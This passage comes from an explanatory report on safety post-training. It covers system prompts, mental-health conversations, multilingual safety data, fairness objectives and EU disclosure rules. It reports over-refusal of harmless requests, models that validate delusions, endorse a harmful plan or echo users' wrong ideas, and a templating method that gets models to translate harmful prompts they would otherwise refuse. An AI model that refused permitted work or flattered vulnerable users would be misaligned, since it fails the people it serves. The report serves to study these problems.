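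These experiments concern models that misbehave on their own initiative, whereas Rodríguez and colleagues studied harmful requests from users. The same remedy might help with both, since merely describing tools in the prompt was enough to lower refusals. This is still a guess, which could be tested by training a model with and without unused tool descriptions and comparing its refusals.

### The system prompt as a second safeguard

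A company can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it. The system card for Claude Opus 5 compares the model developers get through the API, with no system prompt, to the model consumers get on claude.ai, where Anthropic's system prompt includes safety instructions.

| | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got a harmless response | 96.34% | 98.54% |
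| Harmless requests refused | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Self-harm conversations handled appropriately | 69% | 90% |
| Child-safety conversations handled appropriately | 86% | 99% |
| Election conversations handled appropriately | 91% | 91% |

The first two rows come from single messages and the others from conversations of several turns, in which another Claude model played the user. The model would fail on about 366 out of 10,000 harmful single requests through the API and 146 on claude.ai. Users on claude.ai also got more needless refusals, though these were rare in both settings.

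Anthropic attributes the better handling of harmful requests on claude.ai than through the API to the system prompt. "Thinking", in which the model reasons before it answers, may explain part of the difference, because it was always on in claude.ai, while the API results combine runs with and without it. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in self-harm conversations. The rates there have margins of error of about 9 points, but all four Claude models that Anthropic tested in both settings did 21 to 38 points better on claude.ai.

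Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model sometimes gave people at risk of self-harm long, circuitous answers or speculated about diagnoses. Anthropic added instructions to the claude.ai system prompt to keep answers to these users short, avoid naming methods and leave diagnosis to professionals. It encourages developers who use the API to add similar safeguards, so someone who talks to Opus 5 through a small company's wellbeing app has them only if that company added them. The prompt mixture is the same for claude.ai users and app users, so it can't account for this difference.

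The mixture may affect how much a system prompt helps. When Cartagena and Teixeira added the same short safety instructions to agents' system prompts, the share of runs without a forbidden tool call rose from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Instructions that encouraged proactive tool calls lowered the shares to 16% and 74%. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, safety instructions cut the share of chat refusals that turned into unsafe calls from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B, but only from 25% to 23% in Mistral 7B.

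Training presumably explains some of these differences between models, though the experiments don't identify which part of training is responsible. They show how easily a business customer could weaken a safeguard by accident. A customer who instructs a model to use every available tool may only want it to be thorough, and may not realize that the instruction affects safety.

### Mental health over long conversations

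People seeking emotional support are especially exposed to failures in long conversations because they may return to the same chat for weeks. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) describes an example in which ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages gives an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI explained that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer.

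*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, 2026) tested three models in mental-health conversations with simulated users. The models first crossed a safety boundary after an average of 9.21 turns when the user followed a fixed progression, and after 4.64 turns when the user adapted to the model's replies. The kind of pressure therefore matters as well as the length of the conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that a safe first answer doesn't reliably predict how a model behaves over 101 turns.

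In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models over a longer period. They sent each model the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user who is isolated and short of sleep. He begins with mild odd experiences and gradually develops delusions, some of them about AI. Four trained psychology students rated whether each reply treated his state as a possible clinical problem. The table shows seven of the models.

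| | First day it recognised a clinical problem | First day of stable recognition | Days it advised him to step away from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 5 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 10 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 21 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 21 | 22 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | never | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | never | never | 0 |

Four of the 15 models never recognised the problem. They offered more emotional support as the user got worse, which may have felt kind, but they did not challenge his beliefs. GPT-5.1 Instant recognised the problem but presented itself as the source of help and never advised him to take a break from using it.

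Earlier recognition isn't always better. Sterna and colleagues call Claude Haiku 4.5's response premature because by day 3 the user had reported only mild experiences. An assistant that reacts this early could turn every conversation with someone who is merely tired and worried into a referral, which is close to a needless refusal.

The experiment can't show that length itself delayed recognition, because the user's messages also became more alarming as the conversation grew. A model that failed on day 25 might have recognised the crisis if it had been given that message alone, or it might still have missed it. Each model also had only one conversation, and the user's messages were fixed, so they couldn't change in response to good advice.

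How a user describes a crisis can change a model's response, even at the same point in a conversation. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) gives an example in which a school principal with suicidal thoughts made comparable disclosures to Olmo 3 7B. When he expressed plain distress, the model urged him to talk to someone he trusted. When he expressed the crisis as part of a spiritual delusion, it endorsed his harmful plan. This may be because the model had learned to respond to familiar expressions of distress more than to the danger behind them.

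Conversations about ordinary health questions can also go wrong over several turns. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that some models that first declined to choose an answer later accepted correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate, up to 50%. Such a model might confirm a patient's mistaken idea about an illness simply because the patient brought it up.

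Language could add to these differences. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two widely used models assessed stigma and the severity of depression differently in English and Chinese. The study used translated material, so the translations may account for some of the difference. A model that underestimates depression in one language might also take longer to detect a crisis in that language, but testing this would require varying language and conversation length together.

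Some of these failures happen because the task is hard. Slow deterioration is difficult to notice when each message differs only slightly from the last, and a chatbot can't see that someone has stopped eating or washing. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 improved quickly. On a new mental-health test in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% for the August 2025 version to 92.6% for the version launched on October 3.

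Seven weeks is little time for new pretraining, so changes in post-training probably produced most of that gain. The scores don't show whether it came from new prompts, better example answers or different rewards, and they don't represent typical use. OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that the update reduced faulty answers by 65% in real mental-health conversations, compared with about 90% on the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* cites a company figure of over 95% reliability in longer, more challenging conversations.

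OpenAI later gave ChatGPT summaries of safety-relevant context to help it recognise risks that become clear only over time. OpenAI reports that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases, with no meaningful change in users' preferences in everyday chats. This seems to be a change to the product more than to the prompt mixture. If so, people who use the same model through another company's app may not benefit.

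## What happens when the mixture is changed

To isolate the effect of the prompt mixture, researchers have to start from one model, change its training data, and measure harmful answers and needless refusals again, rather than compare finished models. A developer can add safety data in more languages or harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, train more often on a small group's data, or change what the training optimises.

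### Human-written prompts in six languages

An early experiment of this kind used prompts from native speakers instead of translations. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid speakers of eight languages to write about 900 harmful prompts in each language. The writers labelled a prompt as a global harm if people anywhere would recognise it as harmful, and as a local harm if recognising the harm required knowledge of a particular society. About a third of the 7,419 prompts were local. In one of these, a Filipino speaker asked why the Badjao, an indigenous group whom the Philippine school system has neglected, shouldn't get an education.

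That was too few for training, so a language model produced more by rephrasing 100 of the prompts in each language. Two models answered every prompt and GPT-4 picked the better answer, which yielded 5,457 preference pairs. The researchers combined these with 30,000 general-purpose pairs based on translated English prompts. The safety pairs made up about 15% of the mixture, a share they considered realistic for a commercial model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Aya model on this mixture in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic.

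The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 and native speakers each judged harmful. The last column gives the percentage of general requests on which the trained model's answer beat the starting model's.

| | Harmful (GPT-4) | Harmful (people) | Better general answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.8 | 56.7 | – |
| SFT | 11.2 | 25.6 | 67.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 14.4 | 30.5 | 71 |
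| DPO without SFT | 22.3 | 38.3 | 48 |

SFT alone produced the safest model. Adding DPO improved the general answers slightly but also led to a few more harmful ones. Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that developers don't have to sacrifice quality for safety. Their results support this for ordinary questions, but they didn't measure over-refusal, and the starting model still translated best.

People found about twice as many harmful answers as GPT-4 did, but both ranked the methods in the same order. The reductions also include any effect of the general-purpose data, because the baseline is the model before any of this training.

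The benefit varied by language, although each had the same number of seed prompts. Harmful answers fell by 79% in Arabic and 72% in Hindi but by only 32% in French, where harmful answers to local prompts increased.

The most surprising result is that training only on local harms made a model safer on global prompts than training only on global harms did. With SFT followed by DPO, the local-only model gave harmful answers to 8.0% of global prompts, compared with 12.2% for the global-only model. It also did better on local prompts (7.6% against 10.7%). If this holds up, training on local harms, the hardest prompts to collect, makes a model safer for everyone. But some of the advantage may be chance, because it was much smaller with SFT alone, and a model trained on both kinds of harm still gave harmful answers to 12.9% of global prompts, which is odd if local examples help so much.

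### Templates for 44 languages

Paying native speakers soon becomes expensive, and models with safety training often refuse to translate harmful prompts. *How I Aligned Your Model* describes a way around both problems. A language model finds the words that make a prompt harmful and replaces them with a labelled slot. For example, if the prompt asks for a message that persuades teenagers to try a particular drug, the slot is labelled "illicit substance". The sentence is then no longer dangerous, so the model will translate it.

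After a second model has checked the translation, the first model fills the slot directly in the new language. It can use another drug, something harmless such as a sport, or a drug known locally. For the local versions, it draws on a "cultural card", a machine-written list of groups, organisations, events and concepts for each language. Two paraphrases of each template add variety. This process turned 2,000 English prompts into the training part of MSafeTemp, which covers 44 languages.

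The method carries over some errors from its source. Each variant keeps the harm label of the English original, even if naming a local extremist group makes the request more serious. Native and fluent speakers rated the prompts' cultural fit at 4.46 out of 5, but each language they covered had only one or two raters.

The researchers used this data to retrain models that their developers had already tuned as assistants. In the SFT mixture, refusals of harmful prompts made up 10.5% of the training signal, answers to harmless prompts made by the same methods 16%, and general instructions 73.5%. They then ran DPO on pairs of the model's own answers. The table gives percentages before and after both steps, with the two safety measures averaged over many languages.

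| | Attack success | Over-refusal | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |

All four models ended with an attack success rate below 3%, but the effect on needless refusals depended on the starting model. Both Apertus models became safer and refused fewer harmless requests, while Olmo's needless refusals rose sevenfold. Since each model kept its own pretraining, these changes must come from the new post-training.

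Every model also got worse at mathematics. The safety examples don't seem to be the main reason. When the researchers trained five models straight from pretraining on the safety data alone, mathematics scores rose in two, barely changed in two and fell by about 5 points in Apertus 8B. More likely, the new SFT overwrote some of what the models had learned from their developers' own training. The researchers suspect that their general instruction data wasn't good enough and that the SFT was too aggressive. They didn't train a version on the general data alone, which would have helped settle the question.

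Training on a broad mixture of languages evidently made the models more likely to refuse harmful prompts in other languages too. On translated harmful prompts, the attack success rate for Apertus fell from 10.2% to 1.1% in the 43 non-English languages with training data and from 11.0% to 2.3% in 16 languages without it. For Llama, the rate fell from 16.0% in both groups to 2.0% in the first and 2.1% in the second.

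However, training data in a language did not guarantee improvement. The success rate of attacks on Olmo in Amharic, one of the 43 languages, rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Perhaps Olmo had seemed safe in Amharic only because it could barely write the language, and the harmless examples taught it enough Amharic to give harmful answers.

The test favours the trained models to some extent. A GPT-OSS model labelled the answers for the DPO pairs and a related model graded the final results, so the trained models may have learned what GPT-OSS models label as safe. Two judges from another model family often disagreed with the GPT-OSS judge about harm, mostly because the GPT-OSS judge was stricter, but they confirmed that attack success fell substantially in Apertus 8B and Llama. They didn't check Olmo.

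### Harmless look-alikes and who still gets refused

The harmless prompts in this mixture are meant to limit over-refusal, as in the Singlish experiment by Lim and colleagues. MSafeTemp distinguishes harmless prompts that should get a full answer from "bounded" ones, where a useful answer must leave out dangerous details. A model that learns only to answer fully or refuse has no good response to bounded prompts.

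SFT raised over-refusal from 2.7% to 28.4% in Olmo and from 4.5% to 14.1% in Llama, even though the mixture contained more harmless look-alikes than refusals. DPO then lowered it in all four models. After SFT, the models rarely complied with harmful requests, so few harmful prompts yielded both a good and a bad answer to pair. In Apertus 8B, 91% of the DPO pairs came from harmless prompts, so this stage mostly taught the model to answer. That probably explains much of the improvement, although DPO also changed the training objective and added training.

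The increase in Olmo's average refusal rate came entirely from languages other than English, where refusals of harmless look-alikes rose from 2.7% before the training to 19.8% afterwards. In English, the rate barely changed, from 10.3% to 10.1%. Speakers of other languages also got nearly all of the added protection, because attack success in English was only 1.3% before the training.

Whether this trade-off benefits these users depends on what they ask. The trained Olmo gives about 19 fewer harmful answers per 100 harmful requests in languages other than English, but it also refuses about 17 more of every 100 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If people send 100 of these harmless requests for each harmful one, the model refuses about 90 more of them for each harmful answer it avoids.

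Many of these refusals were partial or hedged. When a second judge checked Apertus and Llama and counted only full refusals, most of the rise after SFT disappeared. Some of the "harmless" prompts are also arguably harmful. But a test with similar templates can miss needless refusals elsewhere. Llama's over-refusal rate barely changed on MSafeTemp, while it rose from 4.6% to 24.8% on OR-Bench, a separate English test.

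### Using small languages more often

A developer who can't get more data can still change how often the model sees what there is. A common method for multilingual training is temperature-based sampling. (A setting that controls the randomness of a model's answers is also called temperature, but it is unrelated.) If language $g$ has $n_g$ examples, the chance that the next training example comes from that language is

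$$q_g=\frac{n_g^{1/T}}{\sum_h n_h^{1/T}}.$$

At a sampling temperature of $T=1$, each language keeps its natural share of the training data. Raising $T$ shrinks the differences, and at very high values every language gets the same share. For example, if a dataset has 9,000 examples in English, 900 in Hindi and 100 in Swahili, and the model trains on 10,000 draws, Swahili gets about 100 draws at $T=1$ and about 3,333 at very high $T$.

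| Temperature | English | Hindi | Swahili | Average uses of each Swahili example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 1 |
| 2 | 70.3% | 22.2% | 7.4% | 7 |
| 5 | 49.1% | 31.0% | 20.0% | 20 |
| Very high | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33 |

The law that Rolf and colleagues proposed gives a rough estimate of a sensible temperature. If each group's share of the available data matches its share of the population, and the groups are otherwise alike, the average error over all users is lowest when each group's share of the mixture is proportional to its size raised to the power $1/(1+p)$. This corresponds to a temperature of $T=1+p$, or 1.5 if error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data.

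But their law is based on the number of different examples, and raising the temperature increases a language's share of training only by repeating the examples it already has. At a temperature of 5, Swahili makes up a fifth of the training but still has only 100 prompts. The model may memorise the answers to those prompts without learning to handle new ones, and any mistranslation among them also appears 20 times.

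### Objectives that protect the worst-off group

Sampling by size also doesn't help a large group that gets bad answers. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) studies groups with different preferences. Suppose nine labellers in ten prefer answer A to answer B. A single reward model learns that A wins 90% of the time and scores it about 2.2 points higher than B. The assistant then favours A for everyone, including the people who prefer B.

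Chakraborty and colleagues prove that more data of the same kind can't remove this problem. For group $u$, the distance between the shared reward model's parameters and those that fit the group is at least

$$\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D},$$

where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the feedback, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $D$ limits the size of the features that the reward model uses. With only two groups, this minimum is nine times as large for a group that gives 10% of the feedback as for one that gives 90%.

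The proof assumes that the reward model has no information about which group a user belongs to. That assumption only partly holds for language groups, because a prompt in Swahili identifies the user as a Swahili writer, and one reward model could learn separate preferences for Swahili writers. The result matters more for groups that can't be identified from the prompt.

Their remedy is to learn several reward models. An algorithm guesses which group each labeller belongs to, fits a reward model to each group, reassigns the labellers to the models that best explain their choices, and repeats. Training then maximises the reward of the group that is doing worst:

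$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^{\text{SFT}}\big).$$

Chakraborty and colleagues' method includes the usual penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. In a test with GPT-2, a small early language model, most of the simulated labellers wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. Ordinary training made the reviews positive but didn't make them short. The researchers report that their method outperformed existing ones with both GPT-2 and the larger Tülu 2 7B.

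Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same idea to DPO, so they need no separate reward models. They do need to know each example's group, which they add to the prompt. The objective is

$$\min_\pi\max_g L_g(\pi)=\min_\pi\max_\alpha\sum_g\alpha_g L_g(\pi).$$

The right-hand side is the familiar weighted sum over groups, but the algorithm sets the weights $\alpha_g$ during training instead of taking them from the groups' shares of the data. After each example from group $g$, it multiplies that group's weight by

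$$\exp\!\left(\eta\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\right)$$

and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. In this factor, $\ell$ is the loss on the example, $N/N_g$ corrects for the group's size and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. Groups with persistently high losses gain weight.

Ordinary training and worst-group training can favor different changes to a model. Suppose English has 90% of the data and a loss of 0.2, while Swahili has 10% and a loss of 0.8. A change to the model would raise the English loss to 0.3 and lower the Swahili loss to 0.6. The change is worse under ordinary training because the average loss rises from 0.26 to 0.33, but better under worst-group training because the highest loss falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

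In simulations, Ramesh and colleagues compared their robust method with a simpler one that weights each example by the inverse of its group's size. The simpler method gives every group the same total weight, as a very high sampling temperature does. It did nearly as well as the robust method when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, the simpler method had no effect, while the robust method still helped the worse-off group.

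They also trained Gemma 2B to predict the most popular survey answers in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The robust version of a method similar to DPO had a lower worst-country loss than the standard version, and a smaller gap between the best and worst countries. It gave the most extra weight to the second and fifth groups. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data. In that case, sampling by size would have reduced the weight of a group that needed more.

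Protecting the worst-off group can worsen the average result, so Ramesh and colleagues offer a setting that balances the two goals. If a language has a high loss because its examples are poor translations, the algorithm will also keep increasing the weight of those examples. The tests measured preferences and survey answers, not refusals, so they don't show that the method would give Swahili speakers a more careful assistant. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) applies the worst-case idea to different ways of weighting a model's goals, instead of to groups of people.

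### When customers train the model again

A customer can undo the developer's work on the mixture by fine-tuning the finished model on its own data, even if that data is harmless. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues wrote 1,000 ordinary English examples with Gemini's help and translated them into eight languages. They fine-tuned six small models on one language at a time, then tested them with 440 harmful prompts in English and in the training language. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that three of the models each complied with.

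| Model and training language | English, before → after | Training language, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

Training on translations of the same harmless examples could make a model less safe in both English and Hindi, or less safe in English but apparently safer in Hindi. Qwen's apparent improvement in Hindi is probably not real caution, because the model also became less willing to follow ordinary instructions. The training settings were stronger than usual, but Gemma's compliance with harmful requests still rose under gentler ones.

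A customer who tests the larger model, Gemma 3 4B, only in English could easily miss a rise in harmful compliance in another language. Training on English data hardly changed its compliance with harmful English prompts, and training on other languages mostly lowered it. But after training on Portuguese data, it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as before.

Users can lose protection even if the customer's data doesn't include their language. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, trained a 3.35-billion-parameter Aya model on 1,800 harmless instructions, split equally between English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic classifier then flagged 17.9% of its answers to harmful Korean prompts, up from 5.2%, with no clear change in English. The Korean rate rose just as much when English and Chinese examples replaced the Korean ones.

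The classifier overestimated the damage. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers without knowing which model had written them. All three found a rise, but it was only about 40% to 75% as large as the one the classifier measured. The classifier also flagged more answers to harmless Korean prompts after training, so it may have been responding partly to a change in style. Any study that uses a single judge to compare a model before and after training could have the same problem.

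Nikkumbh and colleagues tried adding 47 of the original model's own refusals to the training data. In the two training runs used for this comparison, the Korean rate was about 17% without the refusals, 8% with one copy of each and 6% with five, so repeating scarce examples helped a little. But over-refusal in English rose from 9.6% in the original model to about 15%, a larger increase than in Korean, although the damage had been mainly in Korean. A different repair changed the training steps so that they conflicted less with the refusals. The Korean rate was higher with this repair, at nearly 10%, but over-refusal in English did not clearly increase. No one has read the answers from either repair, so these figures depend entirely on the classifier.

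### The price of another language

The first languages in a safety mixture seem to provide most of the protection. In the RefusEU experiment by Krasnodębska and colleagues, English data alone removed most of the 70B model's harmful answers in lower-resource languages, and data in eleven more languages removed most of the rest. In the MSafeTemp experiments, the rate of harmful answers to translated prompts was at most 1.2 percentage points higher in languages without training data than in the others. Adding one of these languages to a mixture that already has 44 might therefore prevent about one more harmful answer per 100 harmful requests.

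This estimate is rough because the included and omitted languages differ in other ways, and neither experiment added languages one at a time while keeping the amount of data fixed. It is also an average, and a Hausa speaker might gain much more from new data than an Icelandic speaker. In Apertus, attack success after the training was still 6.9% in Hausa, which had no training data, but had already fallen to 1.8% in Icelandic.

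Adding another language to the training mixture can help some users while making the model worse for others. Olmo's non-English users got more refusals along with more protection, but its mathematics score dropped in English, where the training had made little difference to safety. An English-speaking student could therefore get worse help with homework, while the added protection mostly benefits others. That tradeoff may well be worth it, but a developer who looks only at attack success won't notice it.

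No mixture is neutral enough to avoid such choices. Keeping languages in the proportions in which the data arrived, which amounts to a sampling temperature of 1, favours people who already write a lot online. Giving each language an equal share would make each speaker of Romansh count for thousands of times as much as each speaker of Bengali. Setting shares in proportion to speakers would leave Romansh with almost nothing. A developer could aim for equal results instead, but would then have to decide how many needless refusals are acceptable to prevent one harmful answer.

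## What developers disclose about their post-training data

If no mixture is neutral, users have good reason to ask which one a developer chose. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers to summarise their training content in a short form, which is the main official source of this information for the leading commercial models.

### The forms for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the languages of all the model's training data in one sentence, as "Multilingual, with strong English coverage and substantial representation across EU official languages", along with other languages from around the world. It gives no share for any language and doesn't separate pretraining from post-training, so a Hausa speaker can't tell from it how many Hausa safety prompts, if any, the model was trained on.

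Some of the other answers relate more directly to the prompt mixture. OpenAI ticked "No" for training on people's interactions with the model itself but "Yes" for interactions with its other products, and named ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. The two answers are consistent if the chats were with earlier models. Users can opt out, and the form doesn't show how many did or what languages the rest wrote in.

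OpenAI also generated training data for GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It used more specialised models to add examples where data is scarce, including in some languages it doesn't name. These models "may be used" for safety examples, among other purposes. GPT-6 Astra may therefore have learned some of its refusals in those languages from synthetic data, but OpenAI doesn't confirm this.

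OpenAI's crawler collected web pages until about May 2026, but the newest training data dates from 6 August, four weeks before release. The later data presumably came from users, contractors or other models, and some of it was probably used for post-training.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions post-training more directly, listing "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning", but it describes languages no more precisely. Anthropic writes that it deliberately included a diverse range of languages, such as English, Chinese, French and Spanish, which have many speakers, and Basque, Breton and Korean, which have lower volumes. Korean has tens of millions of speakers, while Breton has perhaps a couple of hundred thousand. Readers can't tell from this whether Korean's share of the data is closer to that of French or Breton.

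Anthropic trained on chats from users who sent feedback or allowed the use of their data. It may also have used its employees' conversations with internal models. Employees of an AI company are an unusual sample of users, but the form doesn't include the amount of data they contributed.

### What EU law asks for

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including an open model, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. Developers have had to publish summaries for new models since 2 August 2025 and have until August 2027 for older ones. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million,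 whichever is higher.

The Commission wants the summary to include every stage "from pre-training to post-training, including model alignment and fine-tuning". Feedback from one model on another's answers belongs in the section on synthetic data, and data that people labelled for the developer belongs under other sources.

However, developers describe the size and languages of their data for all training stages combined, and the Commission does not ask for the exact mix. For text, a developer ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom. OpenAI and Anthropic both ticked the box for more than 10 trillion.

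Pretraining data is so much larger than post-training data that a description of all the training data mostly describes pretraining. A developer that fine-tunes a model on 4 million examples averaging 1,000 tokens each uses 4 billion tokens, or about 0.02% of the 17 trillion text tokens used to train the Swiss model Apertus 1.5. Switching all of those examples from English to Bengali would change the overall language shares by about 0.02 percentage points. Leading developers may use far more post-training data, especially for reinforcement learning, but even a hundred times as much would make up a little over 2% of the total.

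Under the rule, a company that modifies a model already on the market describes only the data it used for the modification. If the modification is post-training, the summary covers only post-training data and can reveal more about it. But leading developers usually release only the finished assistant, so their summaries combine pretraining and post-training data.

The Commission asks developers to focus on the EU's official languages when they describe their data, which gives them little reason to mention other languages, such as Swahili. Developers need to describe regional or demographic features only where the information is "readily available", relevant and practicable to provide, so one that has never counted the dialects in its data has no dialect figures to report.

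This doesn't fit well with the Commission's aim of helping businesses that build on a model assess the diversity of its data, so that they can protect people from discrimination and respect linguistic diversity. A Brussels hospital choosing an assistant for patients who speak Turkish or Lingala couldn't assess that diversity from OpenAI's sentence or Anthropic's list.

The Commission says it limited the required detail to balance disclosure against trade secrets. It wants to keep developers' curation methods confidential, and it demands specifics only where people need them to exercise their rights under EU law. Copyright owners, for example, need to know which websites a developer scraped. The Commission evidently didn't think that people need to know each language's share of the data to protect themselves against discrimination. A percentage rounded to a whole number hardly seems too technical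 for the AI Act, which calls for summaries that are comprehensive and not "technically detailed".

Updated summaries can also omit changes to the data mixture. A developer that trains a model further must revise its summary if the new data changes its answers on the form. Revisions are due every six months, or sooner after a significant change. OpenAI states that its disclosures also apply to all later releases in GPT-6 Astra's lifecycle. Since the form doesn't include each language's share of the data, a developer could halve the Hindi part of its safety data without having to revise the summary.

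### An open developer's summary

The developers of Apertus 1.5 disclose much more. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names their large datasets, links to them and describes how the developers filtered them. They did not train on user data. The pretraining text covers more than 1,000 languages, and the amount of text in each reflects how common the language is on the web.

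Even the Apertus form describes the languages only in the pretraining data. For post-training, it links to the code that prepares the data. In July 2026 that code was public for the first version of Apertus and "soon to come" for version 1.5. The developers ticked "Yes" for synthetic data but did not name any model that generated it.

The useful disclosure is the data itself, because anyone can download it and count the rows. The Swiss AI Initiative has published the fine-tuning mixture for the first version of its model, with 3.94 million rows, and smaller sets that include 46,100 rows for Romansh and 8,370 for Africa. A reader can therefore object that the set for one language has more than five times as many rows as the set for a continent. No one can make a comparable objection about GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, because the relevant numbers aren't public.

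### How an outside group graded the forms

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has graded most of the summaries it could find. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method, which groups 242 checks into two scores. The transparency score measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness score measures whether people can find the information and understand it well enough to act on it.

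Developers were slow to publish summaries. In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that there were still no meaningful summaries for models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3. By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found five summaries after an exhaustive search. In August 2026, just after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab counted 39, of which it had evaluated 38, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* later listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but don't have it.

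The August summaries mostly earned a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Many developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they used. None listed the websites it had crawled, although the Commission asks for the top 10% of domains by volume. Some summaries didn't make clear which models they covered, and Google used one document for a family of models that it trained in different ways. The Lab also objected to vague wording, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may" filter illegal content in a certain way.

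Developers who leave out domain names appear not to be following the template, but the template doesn't require them to report language shares. Stricter enforcement could therefore produce much better summaries that still contain no information about the prompt mixture.

The table gives transparency and usefulness scores, in that order, from the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*. Both are out of 100, and a dash means the Lab gave no usefulness score.

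| | Overall | General information | User data | Synthetic and other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | 86 / 96 | 68 / 93 | 100 / – | 100 / – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66 / 47 | 66 / 90 | 74 / 50 | 89 / 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 / 53 | 72 / 54 | 45 / 50 | 78 / 58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57 / 48 | 71 / 78 | 45 / 50 | 51 / 41 |

OpenAI disclosed more than Anthropic about its user and synthetic data, mainly by naming products and models. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that Anthropic lists neither the services that supplied its user data nor the models that generated its synthetic data.

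A high score doesn't mean that a reader can learn much about the mixture, because the Lab designed its checks around the template and the needs of copyright owners and people whose personal data is involved. GPT-6 Astra scored 90 for usefulness in the General information section, which contains the description of languages. Apertus 1.5 got full marks for transparency about synthetic data, although its developers only ticked a box.

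OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra all scored 66 or 67 for transparency and 47 for usefulness. OpenAI probably gave similar answers each time, even if its post-training data changed between models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked leading developers about security and safety, and more than 30 companies about copyright. The Commission also contacted developers that hadn't published a summary.

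### A voluntary index and a Californian law

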